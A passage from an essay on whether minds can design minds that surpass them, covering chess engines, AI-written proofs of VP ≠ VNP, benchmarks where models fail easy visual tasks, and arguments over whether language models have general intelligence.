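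People no longer have to rely only on the fossil record, because they have built machines that outperform them at many intellectual tasks, with chess an early example. Yudkowsky estimates very roughly that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 ran at 2.8 billion operations a second, less than one three-millionth of that, and was far stronger than the former world champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov's brain was remarkably good at chess for an organ that didn't evolve to play it, but a program designed for chess needed far less computation.

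Chess is a narrow skill, and for a long time machines did nothing comparable in research mathematics, but that has changed quickly. In June 2026, Howlett reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that people had failed to prove since the late 1970s (computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

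The conjecture concerns two ways to calculate a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, both combine every product that takes one number from each row and column, but the determinant subtracts half of the products and the permanent adds them all. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> such products, but a shortcut finds its determinant in a few thousand steps of arithmetic. The new proofs show that, for ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

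These results are good evidence that people can design something that outperforms them. They don't show whether anyone can improve a brain, since none of them came from altering one. They also don't directly test the proportionality thesis, which is about how well a machine can design other machines.

Language models depend partly on the human mind, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They start with much of human culture but without the structure of a human brain. Their makers also don't fully understand how they work. The linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen says of AI researchers, "we do not understand why we were successful". Like the people who improved the rolling wheel, these researchers found changes that worked without having a good theory of why. So people may be able to build things they can't understand.

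It may still limit what they get out of it. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules for 2027 limit each author to five papers, make submissions public, and require a video for each in which an author explains the work. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, the committee worries about people who can represent an answer without grasping it. A computer can confirm that such an answer is correct, but someone has to understand a proof to see which of its ideas might solve another problem.

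### Failing at easy things

Success at hard problems doesn't guarantee success at easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people can answer, written in groups of four close variants. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

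The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The weakest of the 18 models did much worse. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, will get four questions in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The researchers also built each group of questions from one that at least one of five models had gotten wrong, so the test isn't a fair sample of easy tasks.

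Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about images, also found that models were consistently weak at tasks people find easy. Human ancestors depended on vision for hundreds of millions of years but never needed to prove theorems about permanents. It makes sense that people would keep an advantage longest at something they evolved to do, and that they would easily overlook it because seeing feels effortless.

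The advantage is shrinking, however. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 percent. The test's makers used to say on its website that these people outperformed every model, the best of which had scored 81.9 percent, but have now crossed out that claim.

### Strange intelligence and general intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that people should expect such unevenness from a mind with a different structure and history. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there is no neutral way to weight the many possible goals and environments, they think any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. They call AI "strange" and human intelligence "familiar" because people are used to the human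 pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

One absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone changes the picture in ways that people can't see, and critics have taken such errors as proof that these systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions lead people into mistakes that might look just as ridiculous to a creature that doesn't make them. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has broad abilities, because the correlations that make IQ informative about people may not hold for machines.

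This is a good reason not to expect machines to become just like people before they surpass them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds are built differently from machines. That is less certain, since two very different designs can both do a task perfectly, as when a calculator and a careful accountant get the same totals.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego go further in a Comment in *Nature*, concluding that current language models already have general intelligence, as Johnson reports for the university. They argue that general intelligence requires strong performance in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, but not perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or a body. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking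 communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Their reply to the objection that models make things up is that people have false memories and biases too.

They judge machines by the same kinds of evidence people use to judge one another, at three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 study, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did actual humans. The next is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. In their view, the leading models had reached both of these levels. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They don't consider this level necessary for general intelligence, and the proofs of late 2026 have brought machines much closer to it.

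Chen and his colleagues conclude that current models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that people are general in any strong sense, could accept the comparison and conclude that neither people nor machines are. Chen and his colleagues make a good case that machines have something like human versatility. They don't show that either kind of mind has no fixed limit, nor do they claim to.

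The history of AI is better evidence for extensibility than anything in the fossil record, because it includes cases in which people improved a design step by step until it surpassed them. But in chess and formal mathematics, designers can tell when they have made progress even if they don't understand it, because a chess program either wins or doesn't, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Extensibility would also have to cover theories of consciousness, for which designers have no such test, and abilities that nobody has thought of, for which they can't make one.
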